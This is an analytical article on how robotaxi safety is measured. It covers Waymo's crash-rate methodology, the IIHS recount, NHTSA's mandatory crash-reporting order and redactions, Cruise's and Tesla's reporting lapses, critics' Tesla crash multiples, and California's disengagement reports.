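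Readers can't tell from a partial release how large the selection effect is, because that depends on how many other measures the company looked at. Nor can they tell why a quarter's data is missing, since the reason could be embarrassment, legal advice or a shortage of analysts. A company could remove much of the doubt by announcing its measures and publication dates before the data come in, as medical researchers do when they register a trial.

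## Why is Waymo's published record easier to check?

Waymo also chooses which figures to show, but readers have to take much less of its record on trust. Its crash counts come from reports it must file with NHTSA, and its human baselines come from public police records for the same areas. Only the mileage figures come solely from Waymo, which voluntarily publishes the miles its cars drive in each city with no human driver in the car.

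### From crash reports to a percentage

Waymo's latest release covers 271.3 million rider-only miles to the end of June 2026. About 92 million of those were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

Waymo starts by counting the crashes in which anyone was hurt, inside its car or outside it, whoever was to blame. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was parked in a valid space, because police data don't count such vehicles either. That leaves 183 crashes:

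183 ÷ 271.3 = 0.67 per million miles

For the human rate, Waymo takes injury crashes from state police records and divides the number of passenger vehicles involved by the miles that such vehicles drove on the same kinds of road. It has to count vehicles rather than crashes because a fleet's record counts its own vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, each has had one crash in 100 miles, although there was only one crash in 200 miles of driving. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate with the 1.9 figure makes the fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

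Waymo then corrects the human crash rate for unreported crashes. It uses the NHTSA estimate, which Tesla also cites, that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and divides the rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half.

Waymo also corrects for where its cars drive, because ride-hailing trips cluster in dense districts where all drivers crash more often. It splits each city into cells of about half a square mile and weights each cell's human crash rate by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. The same kind of reweighting removes the effect of road type from Tesla's figures.

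After both corrections the human rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 1,024 over Waymo's distance. The reduction is

1 − (0.67 ÷ 3.77) ≈ 0.82

or 82%. The next table gives the same calculation for all three of Waymo's main outcomes. The ranges allow only for chance in Waymo's own counts.

| Outcome, to June 2026 | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% range |
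|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The previous release, which Waymo (2026) announced in June, covered 220.6 million miles to the end of March and put the reductions at 94%, 82% and 82%. The serious-injury figure has improved since then because Waymo recorded no new serious-injury crashes in 51 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about eight. Waymo's count could still rise, because it takes the severity from police reports that it requests and marks a crash as "unknown" until the report arrives.

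### How much the corrections add

Both corrections are estimates, and both make Waymo look better. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to 74%. The location correction raised the estimated human injury rate by 29% when Waymo introduced it in October 2024. If its effect is still that large, the reduction would be 77% without it and 66% without either correction.

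Removing both corrections would be unfair to Waymo, though, because its federal reports include injuries that nobody told the police about, and its cars drive in busier places than most people do. But it is uncertain how large the corrections should be. The 32% is based on national crash and insurance data and a telephone survey. It has no confidence range, and Waymo concedes that people in its cities may report crashes more or less often than people elsewhere.

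The airbag figure avoids that problem. Nobody has estimated how many airbag crashes go unreported, so Waymo makes no correction for them, and the reduction is still 82%. The figure also helps address the concern that robotaxis often travel empty and so have fewer people on board to injure, because an airbag can fire in an empty car.

Waymo leads with crashes in which an airbag deployed in *any* vehicle. This gives a less flattering result than counting only airbags in its own cars, which would have shown a 95% reduction. Waymo's cars are often hit from behind, and in those crashes usually only the other car's airbag deploys.

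The location correction can't account for time of day because the public mileage data are yearly averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do an unusually large share of their driving then, the baseline is too low and Waymo's advantage is understated. The advantage could also be overstated, because half a square mile can contain both a fast through road and quiet back streets, and the software may choose the safer streets.

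### The files behind the figures

Waymo posts four data files with each release. They contain the miles driven in each city, a list of crashes, comparisons by city and crash type, and the human and Waymo mileage in each half-square-mile cell. A researcher who distrusts the location correction can redo or replace it.

Waymo's list of crashes gives the federal report number for each crash and shows which outcomes Waymo counted it under. NHTSA removes addresses from the accounts it publishes, but Waymo's own file gives the date and place of each crash, so an outsider can look for the matching police report or news story.

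For example, a reader can trace Waymo's treatment of report 30270-4768 this way. A minibike rider fell off, and the empty minibike tumbled into the path of a Waymo car. The federal report lists no injuries because the rider's injury didn't come from the collision with the car. Waymo still counts it as an injury crash, on the grounds that a police database would.

Waymo records changes of method in a public log, the *Release Notes*, with links to the old data. It at first left out crashes in which someone reported an injury of unknown severity, but began including them in October 2024 (Waymo, 2025). It thanked two outsiders, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, whose queries had led to some of that release's changes. In January 2025 Waymo reported that one column in its crash list had used the old rule by mistake, wrongly marking eight injury crashes as having no injury. The error hadn't affected the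 published rates. By contrast, after Tesla replaced its Autopilot figures in 2023, Goodall had to recover the old ones from the Internet Archive.

The log also shows Waymo dropping comparisons. In June 2025 it took police-reported crashes off its main page, explaining that Californian police records miss many minor crashes. That September it announced that it was ending its comparison for crashes with any property damage, because NHTSA had changed which minor crashes companies must report. Both reasons are sound, but Waymo's results had also been weaker for police-reported crashes. In its study of the first 7.1 million miles, the reduction was 55% for those crashes and 80% for injury crashes. Readers could still find the police-reported comparison in the download files.

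### The study at 56.7 million miles

The method on the website comes from papers by Waymo's researchers. The main one, by Kusano and colleagues, appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covered 56.7 million rider-only miles to January of that year. Waymo had 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over that distance. According to InsideEVs, 31.1 million of the miles were in Phoenix, 18.2 million in San Francisco, 6.4 million in Los Angeles and about 800,000 in Austin.

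Kusano and colleagues also sorted the crashes into eleven types, which helps show where the reduction comes from. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and that pattern has held since. Through June 2026, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes at intersections over the distance Waymo drove, while Waymo had 15. Waymo had two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72 expected, and seven involving pedestrians, compared with 93 expected.

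Rear-end collisions fell much less, from 169 expected to 88, and they now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Other drivers can still hit a car that is stopped at a red light. Waymo's cars may also brake in ways that surprise the driver behind, and the counts don't show how much each explanation contributes.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) supports part of this pattern without relying on any company's mileage. It compares the mix of crash types in driverless cars' federal crash reports with the mix among human drivers. If one type of crash falls by more than the total does, its share of all crashes must shrink. By Waymo's own numbers, intersection crashes make up 39% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers and 8% of those Waymo had. But a change in the mix can't show that the overall rate fell, because a fleet could have fewer intersection crashes and many more of every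 other kind.

Peer review is a limited check on Waymo's figures. Reviewers judge whether a method is sound and the results support the conclusions, but they don't normally inspect a company's mileage logs. Waymo's employees also made the many small decisions about which crashes to count.

The published RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) sets out good practice for comparing the crash records of automated vehicles and human drivers, which leaves less room for choices that favour the company. It asks researchers to match the two sets of data as closely as they can and to deal openly with differences in crash reporting. Fifteen people wrote it, including Waymo staff and two researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). It is being turned into an international standard.

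The checklist recommends reporting crashes per mile, whereas Tesla advertises miles between collisions. Suppose one system goes a million miles between crashes against a baseline of 750,000, and another goes 500,000 against a baseline of 250,000. Both go 250,000 miles further than their baselines, but the first has cut crashes per mile by 25% and the second by 50%.

In an appendix, Kusano and colleagues graded their own study against the checklist. Readers can use a checklist to spot a bad comparison, but not to confirm that the underlying mileage is right.

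### An outside recount

In July 2026, IIHS published a recount of Waymo's crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used the same federal reports but made them comparable with police records by removing trivial incidents from the robotaxi count, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human count.

The researchers began with 1,692 reports from all companies between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped those that happened off public roads, weren't really crashes or didn't involve the automation, which left 736. They read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had carried no "expensive automation sensors" and no company name. Two of the three researchers had to agree. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups.

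Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over 50 million miles. The human rate came from police records for the same urban areas, without freeways:

(64 ÷ 50) ÷ 4.06 = 1.28 ÷ 4.06 ≈ 0.32

That is 68% fewer crashes, with a range of 60% to 75%. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%.

The result depends on the researchers' judgement, and readers can use the published tables to test how much. Before the researchers removed the trivial incidents, driverless Waymo cars had 372 crashes, a rate 1.8 times the human one. If only the 25 "yes" answers counted, Waymo's rate would be 88% below the human one. The researchers judged 308 incidents too minor to report, and they would have to have wrongly dismissed 139 of them for the two rates to be equal. They also checked their answers against signs of police involvement in the federal data, which appeared in 68% of the "yes"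 cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

The IIHS injury results agree closely with Waymo's, although the two methods count very different numbers of crashes. IIHS found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers. Waymo's current figures are 0.67 and 3.77, each about two and a half times the IIHS figure. The ratio of Waymo's crash rate to the human rate is therefore nearly the same, at 0.19 using the IIHS figures and 0.18 using Waymo's.

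Waymo told Claims Journal (2026) that the IIHS data validated its earlier analysis. That is fair for the crash counts and the human baseline, but not for the mileage, which Teoh and colleagues took from Waymo because there was no other source. IIHS also has some connections to Waymo. Two of the study's authors helped write the RAVE checklist, and Waymo's safety page carries an endorsement from the institute's chief research officer.

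Wrong mileage is unlikely to explain Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes. If Waymo had overstated its distance by a tenth, the reduction would still be about 80%. The advantage would disappear only if Waymo had driven fewer than 50 million miles instead of 271 million, and a discrepancy that large would be hard to hide from regulators, staff and paying passengers.

The recount stops at the end of 2024, and Waymo has driven more than 220 million miles since then. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading crash accounts one by one can't continue as the fleets grow.

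### Why the answer differs by city

The two analyses disagree most about individual cities. *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, October 2026) describes a study that found the widest gap between robotaxis and human drivers in Phoenix. IIHS also found its largest reduction there, at 76%, followed by 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes. Waymo's own injury figures show the largest reduction in San Francisco and one of the smallest in Phoenix.

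| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's human baseline | Reduction | IIHS human baseline, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 1.42 |

Waymo's crash rate doesn't vary much between cities, so which city looks best depends largely on the human baseline. Once corrected for unreported injuries, the IIHS baseline almost exactly matches Waymo's in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is 1.6 times as high in Austin and 3.6 times as high in San Francisco.

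Geography probably explains most of the gap in San Francisco. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city itself, where streets are crowded. Waymo's baseline is therefore probably closer to the truth, and the 35% is probably too low. Teoh and colleagues also suspect an error in the federal mileage for the area, which rose by more than a quarter in 2024 and so lowered the human crash rate.

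The choice of baseline also affects the headline figure, because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes expected for human drivers under Waymo's method. If Waymo's baseline for that city were replaced with the IIHS baseline, corrected for unreported injuries, the overall reduction would be 71% instead of 82%.

Waymo's baseline for San Francisco also fell between the March and June releases of 2026, from 7.25 to 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. If the underlying police data stayed the same, the 15 million miles added that quarter were in places where human drivers have only about 4.3 injury crashes per million miles. The service has probably been spreading into quieter districts. The location correction is designed to account for this, but readers need to check the baseline before comparing releases.

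Other baselines would set a higher standard. Streetsblog SF (2026) reported the IIHS findings but argued that the average human driver is far too low a standard. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues accept that a crash rate below this average doesn't make a service "safe", but defend the comparison because it reflects how people really drive.

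Waymo's cars could also be compared with professional drivers. KFYI's *Study Shows Robo Taxis Are More Dangerous In NYC* (July 2026) reported that Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans had found Waymo's cars more dangerous than New York's human-driven cabs. Waymo doesn't publish driverless mileage for New York, and KFYI links the finding to how few miles the cars had driven there, so it is weak evidence about the service elsewhere. Waymo says that no public source gives both crashes and mileage for taxis and ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes. It has worked with the insurer Swiss Re on a comparison that uses insurance claims instead.

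### What remains unknown

David Zipper, who writes about transport policy, argued in January 2026 that we still don't know whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. That is true for deaths. Waymo says it has too few miles to detect a significant difference. At the human rate in the IIHS data, which count every vehicle involved, its cars would have been in about six fatal crashes over that distance. We also don't know whether any other operator's cars are safer, because none publishes enough mileage. Teoh and colleagues judged 41 crashes of driverless cars from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, serious enough to report, but couldn't calculate a rate.

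The evidence on injuries on city streets where Waymo operates is much stronger than Zipper's conclusion suggests. The IIHS recount, published six months after his article, found a ratio of 0.32, far below 1. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the driverless cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

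The comparison is limited in scale partly because it covers only surface streets. Waymo has begun to drive on freeways but says it has too few miles there to compare. Its cities also get almost no snow. The roads its cars use differ from those human drivers use in ways that the baselines may not capture. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, although the human records often leave out the speed limit. San Francisco's low limits may explain much of this difference, but so might routing software that favors slower streets.

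Crash rates also leave out harm that doesn't involve a collision. In early March 2026, a driverless Waymo reportedly blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (thevergetoday.pages.dev) points out that such delays rarely reach the federal data. Most of them therefore can't affect Waymo's percentages.

The rates also leave out traffic violations unless someone gets hit. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reported that Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta had driven past the extended stop arms of school buses while children were getting off. In San Francisco, the cars regularly pull into bike lanes to drop off passengers. A cyclist there is suing the company after a passenger opened a door into the cyclist's path. Christopher White, who runs the San Francisco Bicycle Coalition, said Waymo had told advocates that respecting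 bike lanes was "too high a bar" because customers expect to get out in them.

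## What do mandatory crash reports add, and what do they leave out?

Outsiders could count Waymo's crashes for themselves because the company has to report them to the government. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required Waymo, Tesla and about a hundred other companies to report certain crashes. For companies that publish no safety figures, these reports are often the only crash data the public can see.

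### What companies must report

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies only to manufacturers and operators that NHTSA has named, 106 of them in May 2026. It does not require car owners to report anything.

The order covers a crash if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A failed attempt to switch the system on during that time also counts. Tesla's own figures use a five-second window. NHTSA says the 30-second window allows for the handover between car and driver, and for drivers' confusion about whether the car is driving itself.

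The deadline depends on the kind of system and on what happened in the crash.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag fired, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle needed towing | No report | Five days |
| Property damage probably above $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
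| Property damage probably $1,000 or less | No report | 15th of the next month, but only if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

An airbag deployment or a tow-away makes a crash reportable, whichever vehicle it happened to. If a driver runs a red light and hits a robotaxi, and only the driver's own airbag fires, the robotaxi's operator must still report the crash within five days. Most of the crashes that the $1,000 threshold excludes are minor bumps in which another driver hit a stationary robotaxi. NHTSA says that reports of such bumps rarely help it find defects.

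The order defines a crash broadly, as any physical impact that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury. In September 2026 a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and a rider later claimed to have sought medical care. According to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, an entry in an online registry of such incidents, the federal record lists this as a crash with a fixed object and a minor injury that required hospital treatment.

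"Notice" is also a broad term, covering any information a company receives about a crash, even unverified, from any source, including a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit. The five days run from when the company receives that information, not from the crash. The company must send an update if it later learns something new about certain details, such as the severity of an injury, but it doesn't have to look for more information.

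The 2025 amendment narrowed the range of crashes companies must report. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, companies previously had to report every crash of an automated system, however slight, and Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. They had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA estimates that the changes cut the industry's paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

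Because of the June 2025 amendment, some crashes disappear from the reports for reasons unrelated to safety. Counts of airbag crashes are a better guide to trends because NHTSA did not change the requirement to report them. The amendment also removed a useful check on Tesla. While companies had to report Level 2 tow-away crashes, an outsider could in principle have compared Tesla's tow-away crashes with the national tow-away count that Tesla uses as its baseline. Both figures would have covered the same type of crash, though the comparison would still have required Tesla's mileage.

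### What the reports are for

In its May 2026 notice *Agency Information Collection Activities*, NHTSA calls the order "an early-warning mechanism" for defects and says it did not design the programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons of different technologies. In response to public comments, the agency refused to collect mileage, saying that this would change the programme's focus and add to companies' work, and that it could ask for mileage when it investigated a particular company. It also declined to collect reports of near misses.

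A count without mileage is often enough to find defects. Avride, which develops self-driving cars, is one of the operators that file reports under the order. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes of its cars, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Some had changed lanes into other vehicles, and others had failed to stop for slow or stationary ones. Avride replied that its incidents had become steadily less frequent relative to its mileage. That may well be true, but it didn't remove the fault. In August the company recalled 223 vehicles because older versions of the software could change lanes or merge without yielding, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*.

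NHTSA rejected proposals for independent verification for the same reason. It wants reports while the evidence is fresh, and checking each one first would delay them. NHTSA can investigate the crashes that look important and compare reports with police records, news stories and complaints. This makes sense for an early warning, but it leaves researchers who download the data with a mixture of established facts and allegations.

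The reports are especially poor for comparing makers of Level 2 systems. According to Lambert, Tesla files about 85% of the industry's Level 2 reports, nearly 4,000 crashes so far, but its systems probably also drive more miles than anyone else's. Tesla's cars automatically report crashes to the company, whereas many other makers hear about a crash only if the owner tells them. NHTSA warns that companies with better data connections may report more crashes simply because they learn of more.

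Crashes that other makers never learn of could greatly change Tesla's share of the total. If Tesla's 4,000 crashes are 85% of those reported, the other makers together reported about 700. If they learned of only one in five of their reportable crashes, their true total would be about 3,500, and Tesla's share would drop from 85% to a little over half. The one-in-five rate is hypothetical, and nobody knows the real figure.

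Consumer Reports thinks the definition of notice lets companies avoid reporting by not collecting crash data. Ford learned of a fatal BlueCruise crash from social media, although it was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system. Consumer Reports wants any company that can monitor its vehicles to be required to identify and report crashes. NHTSA kept the definition and said that notice can come from any source. That doesn't answer the objection, because Ford had no information from any source until the post appeared. Under the current rule, a company that invests in detecting crashes ends up with a longer public list of crashes than one that doesn't.

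The order runs for three years from April 2025. NHTSA plans to replace it with a permanent regulation, and the public would be able to comment on a proposed text. The agency says it will keep considering the 30-second window as it works on the rule. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA is also preparing separate requirements for how automated vehicles must behave on the road, and its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, hopes to finish them before President Trump's term ends.

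### What companies can keep out of public view

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies can claim that three fields contain confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within the conditions the system is designed for, and the narrative, a written account of what happened. NHTSA still receives all three. It tells companies to keep their requests narrow. A request does not guarantee confidentiality, but the agency withholds the information until its chief counsel decides.

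Tesla claims confidentiality for almost everything it can. Lambert found that it had redacted 99.9% of the narratives in its driver-assistance reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota had redacted almost none. Tesla also redacted the narratives in its robotaxi reports until May 2026, when it released all 17 it had filed by then.

Because the software version is redacted, readers can't tell whether a crash involved FSD (Supervised) or the older Autopilot, so they can't compare Tesla's published FSD collision count with its federal reports. They also can't see whether crashes became more common after a particular update. Without the second field, they can't tell whether a driver was using the system somewhere it was not designed to work. The redacted narrative matters most, because without it a crash that the software caused can look the same as one in which a lorry hit a Tesla waiting at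 a red light.

The reports still contain enough detail for Lambert to match them to local news stories. Hill and Parkinson reported further matches in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026). This method can confirm that a known fatal crash involved one of Tesla's systems, but it works only for crashes that local reporters covered, and it rarely establishes what the software did.

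Tesla argued that it would "suffer financial harm" if its robotaxi crash narratives became public, because competitors could use them to judge its progress. Tesla may have a point, since a detailed account of a failure can reveal how a system works. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details deserve protection, but thinks the description of a crash on a public road should carry "a heavy presumption of transparency". Tesla's claim is harder to accept because Waymo and Zoox compete in the same market and publish their own crash narratives.

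The robotaxi narratives were also more favorable to Tesla than many people had expected. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, many of the crashes were clearly other drivers' fault. In six of the 17, another road user hit a stationary Tesla. In one of these, a pedicab clipped the car's mirror, and in another, a turning city bus scraped the car.

### The senators' proposals

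Senators Markey and Blumenthal took up both redaction and mileage in their letter to NHTSA of 16 June 2026. They argued that the agency cannot judge whether a company's public safety claims are true, because it collects neither the mileage nor the methods behind them. In the letter, which Senator Markey's office published, they ask NHTSA to require the following in addition to existing reports:

- the number of vehicles each company has deployed and the miles they travel
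- crash severity, road type and operating conditions
- the data and methods behind any public safety claim
- incidents without a crash, such as blocking an ambulance, stopping without warning or breaking traffic laws.

Adding mileage to the reports would help the most, because it would turn crash counts into rates. NHTSA's objection that this would mean extra work seems weak for the largest companies, since Tesla already displays a live count of FSD miles and Waymo publishes its mileage by city. The objection is stronger for carmakers whose vehicles send back little data, because they would have to estimate how far their customers drive with the system on, and a bad estimate could be more misleading than none.

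The proposal on methods would bring self-reported figures under federal oversight for the first time. NHTSA had already said in May that marketing claims were outside the scope of its notice. Reports of incidents without a crash would fill another gap, since a vehicle's software can be unsafe for a long time before the vehicle hits anything. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service in 2026 after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. The order does not require companies to report such driving unless it leads to a crash. Incidents without a crash are harder to define, however. Two companies can identify a tow-away crash in the same way but may disagree about what makes a stop "unplanned".

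The senators also asked five questions, with a deadline of 6 July, including whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's five-second window and why it lets Tesla redact all details of its crashes. NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a reply. Tesla had released its robotaxi narratives a few weeks before the letter, but the criticism of redaction still applied to its far more numerous driver-assistance reports.

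### Late and incomplete reports

Companies that report late or untruthfully risk a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. A report filed six months late could cost a company about $5 million. Some companies have still reported late or untruthfully.

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's reporting after finding numerous reports that Tesla had filed several months or more after the crashes. Most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla had sent many of them in a single batch. It told NHTSA that a problem with its data collection, which it had since fixed, caused the delays. NHTSA said it would examine the cause and check whether any reports were still missing and whether the late ones were complete. The agency doesn't appear to have announced a penalty.

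When crash reports are late, the most recent months look safer than they were until those reports arrive. Missing reports can also distort year-on-year comparisons. If some crashes from 2025 never reached NHTSA, the increase in Tesla airbag crashes that Motorhead reported for 2026 is overstated.

The Cruise case was more serious. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. Cruise at first left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA, although this was where its software had most clearly made the crash worse.

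Cruise left out the dragging even though more than 100 of its employees knew about it before the company met officials the next day, according to lawyers Cruise hired to investigate. Staff had planned to show officials a video without commentary, but connection problems interfered with some of the showings and nobody described the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses automated vehicles in the state, said it learned of the dragging from another government agency.

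Cruise agreed in September 2024 to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million. That November it admitted to the US Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, also fined Cruise $112,500. These sums were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. The DMV did far more damage when it suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise soon took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

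Cruise could leave out details without redacting anything, because readers of an incomplete account can't see what is missing. Officials discovered the omission because there was a video and several agencies were looking at the same crash. Few minor crashes get that much attention. NHTSA's settlement with Cruise also required the company to report how many vehicles it operated and how many miles they drove, so the agency can collect mileage from a company when it wants to.

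A report filed honestly and on time can also mislead. Electrek (2026), covering a Houston crash, noted that Tesla had listed a remote operator as the driver for the first time. Motorhead found that for two of the five crashes under remote control, Tesla disclosed the remote driving only in the narrative, not in the driver field. Tesla listed the automated system as engaged in all five, which may be correct under the 30-second rule, but a researcher who relied on that field alone would blame the software for a human's mistake. Motorhead found no remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

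Companies sometimes have good reason to correct a crash report. In July 2025 an SUV hit the back of a Tesla robotaxi that was moving forward at 2 mph. Tesla first reported only property damage and later changed the entry to a minor injury with hospital treatment. Tesla wrote in the report's narrative that the safety monitor "later reported pain", so this is the kind of change the order's update rule is meant to produce.

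### How many times worse than humans?

Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor on board, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Critics soon used the federal reports to calculate a crash rate. The most widely repeated result was that the cars were four times worse than human drivers. In February 2026, Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, set out the calculation. Tesla's website gave a US average of one minor collision per 229,000 miles. Over an estimated 800,000 robotaxi miles, that average predicts about 3.5 collisions, and Tesla had reported 14:

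14 ÷ 3.5 = 4

The two numbers measure different things, because Tesla's minor collisions have to meet its 5 mph threshold and the reported robotaxi crashes don't have to. The robotaxi reports include a car that backed into a wooden pole at 1 mph and another whose tyre touched a kerb at 2 mph while parking.

The narratives make a rough correction possible. Of the 15 crashes up to the end of January, about five look severe enough to qualify as minor collisions under Tesla's definition. The cars hit a metal fence at 8 mph, a construction barricade at 9 mph, a kerb at 17 mph after a puncture and a metal chain at 6 mph, and the fifth is the July crash that hurt the safety monitor. Remote operators were driving in the first two. The baseline needs correcting as well, because 229,000 miles includes highways, and Tesla's figure for other roads was 178,000. That predicts about 4.5 collisions over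 800,000 miles, so the ratio is

5 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 1.1

With only five crashes, random variation alone means the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.6. The choice of those five is also a judgement based on short descriptions, and Tesla could replace that judgement with measurements from the cars.

Gioino also compared the robotaxis with a national average of one crash per 500,000 miles, which makes their crash rate look more than eight times as high. That average counts crashes, not crashed vehicles. At the police-recorded rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, human drivers would have had 2.6 over the robotaxis' distance, which reduces the multiple to about five. Most of the robotaxi crashes were also too minor for anyone to call the police. In the IIHS recount, only about a fifth of the crashes were serious enough for that, and a fifth of the robotaxis' 14 is about three,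 close to the 2.6 for human drivers. The true share for Tesla could be higher, because the 2025 amendment had already removed some trivial crashes from the reports.

The mileage is uncertain too. TechSpot divided the nine crashes from July to November 2025 by roughly 500,000 miles and got one crash every 55,000 miles. Gioino put the distance through November at 700,000 miles, which gives one every 78,000 miles for the same crashes. If those are paid miles, as Gioino describes them, they leave out the distance the cars drove without customers, although Tesla had to report crashes on those trips too.

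None of this shows that the robotaxis were as safe as human drivers. All 17 crashes in the released narratives happened with a monitor on board, and nobody outside Tesla knows how many others the monitors prevented. The data can't support a multiple of four or eight.

By Motorhead's tally, the count had grown to 43 crashes through September 2026, 19 in cars with a monitor and 24 in driverless ones. In November, Loynds (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that eight of Tesla's reported crashes had involved the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi. People were supervising in four of those, including two in or near Philadelphia, where Tesla has no licence to run the car without a human. The order treats a prototype of an automated system as an automated system even if a safety operator is in the car, so crashes on test drives count too.

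Motorhead describes a surge in driverless crashes, from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. But Tesla was expanding the service quickly. Tesla's mileage announcements in July and September and Motorhead's total for the end of September don't match the monthly crash counts exactly, but they allow a rough calculation of crashes per mile.

| Period | Driverless crashes | Approximate driverless miles | Miles per crash |
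|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of July 2026 | 9 | 400,000 | 44,000 |
| August | 9 | 600,000 | 67,000 |
| September | 6 | just under 1 million | 160,000 |

On these figures, the crash rate fell while the number of crashes rose. If the rate had been constant, there would have been only about a 1% chance that six or fewer of the 24 crashes happened in the last million miles. Late reports for September could still weaken the trend, and the mileage comes from Tesla, so the figures cast doubt on the surge but don't prove that the service is getting safer.

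### California's disengagement reports

California has collected the mileage data that the federal order lacks, but the safety measure it collected alongside them is a poor one. Under testing rules introduced in 2014, companies that test self-driving cars on the state's public roads must report every year how far they drove and how often the automated system disengaged. A disengagement counts if the technology failed or if the test driver had to take control for safety reasons. Journalists used to rank the companies by miles per disengagement.

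Disengagements were only loosely related to crashes in Google's first report. Between September 2014 and November 2015, its cars drove about 424,000 miles and had 341 reportable disengagements. In 272 of them, the system had detected a fault of its own. In the other 69, the driver had taken over for safety. Google simulated what the car would otherwise have done in those 69 cases and concluded that it would have hit something in 13. A ranking based on disengagements would give those 13 the same weight as the other 328.

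The companies also had a lot of control over their disengagement figures. They decided which takeovers had been necessary for safety, and could leave out any that turned out to be harmless in simulation. They could improve their figures by testing on easy roads or by doing their hardest testing in another state. Worse, the measure could discourage test drivers from intervening, because a driver who takes over at the first sign of trouble adds to the count, while one who waits adds to it only if the wait ends in a crash.

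In 2019 the Chinese company Baidu ranked first, with six disengagements in 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050. Waymo, then widely seen as the leader, had one every 13,219 over 1.45 million miles. With only six disengagements, Baidu's long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles, so the ranking couldn't establish which system was better even if both companies had counted in the same way. Waymo said in early 2020 that the measure gave no useful insight into its system's abilities, and Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt made similar criticisms.

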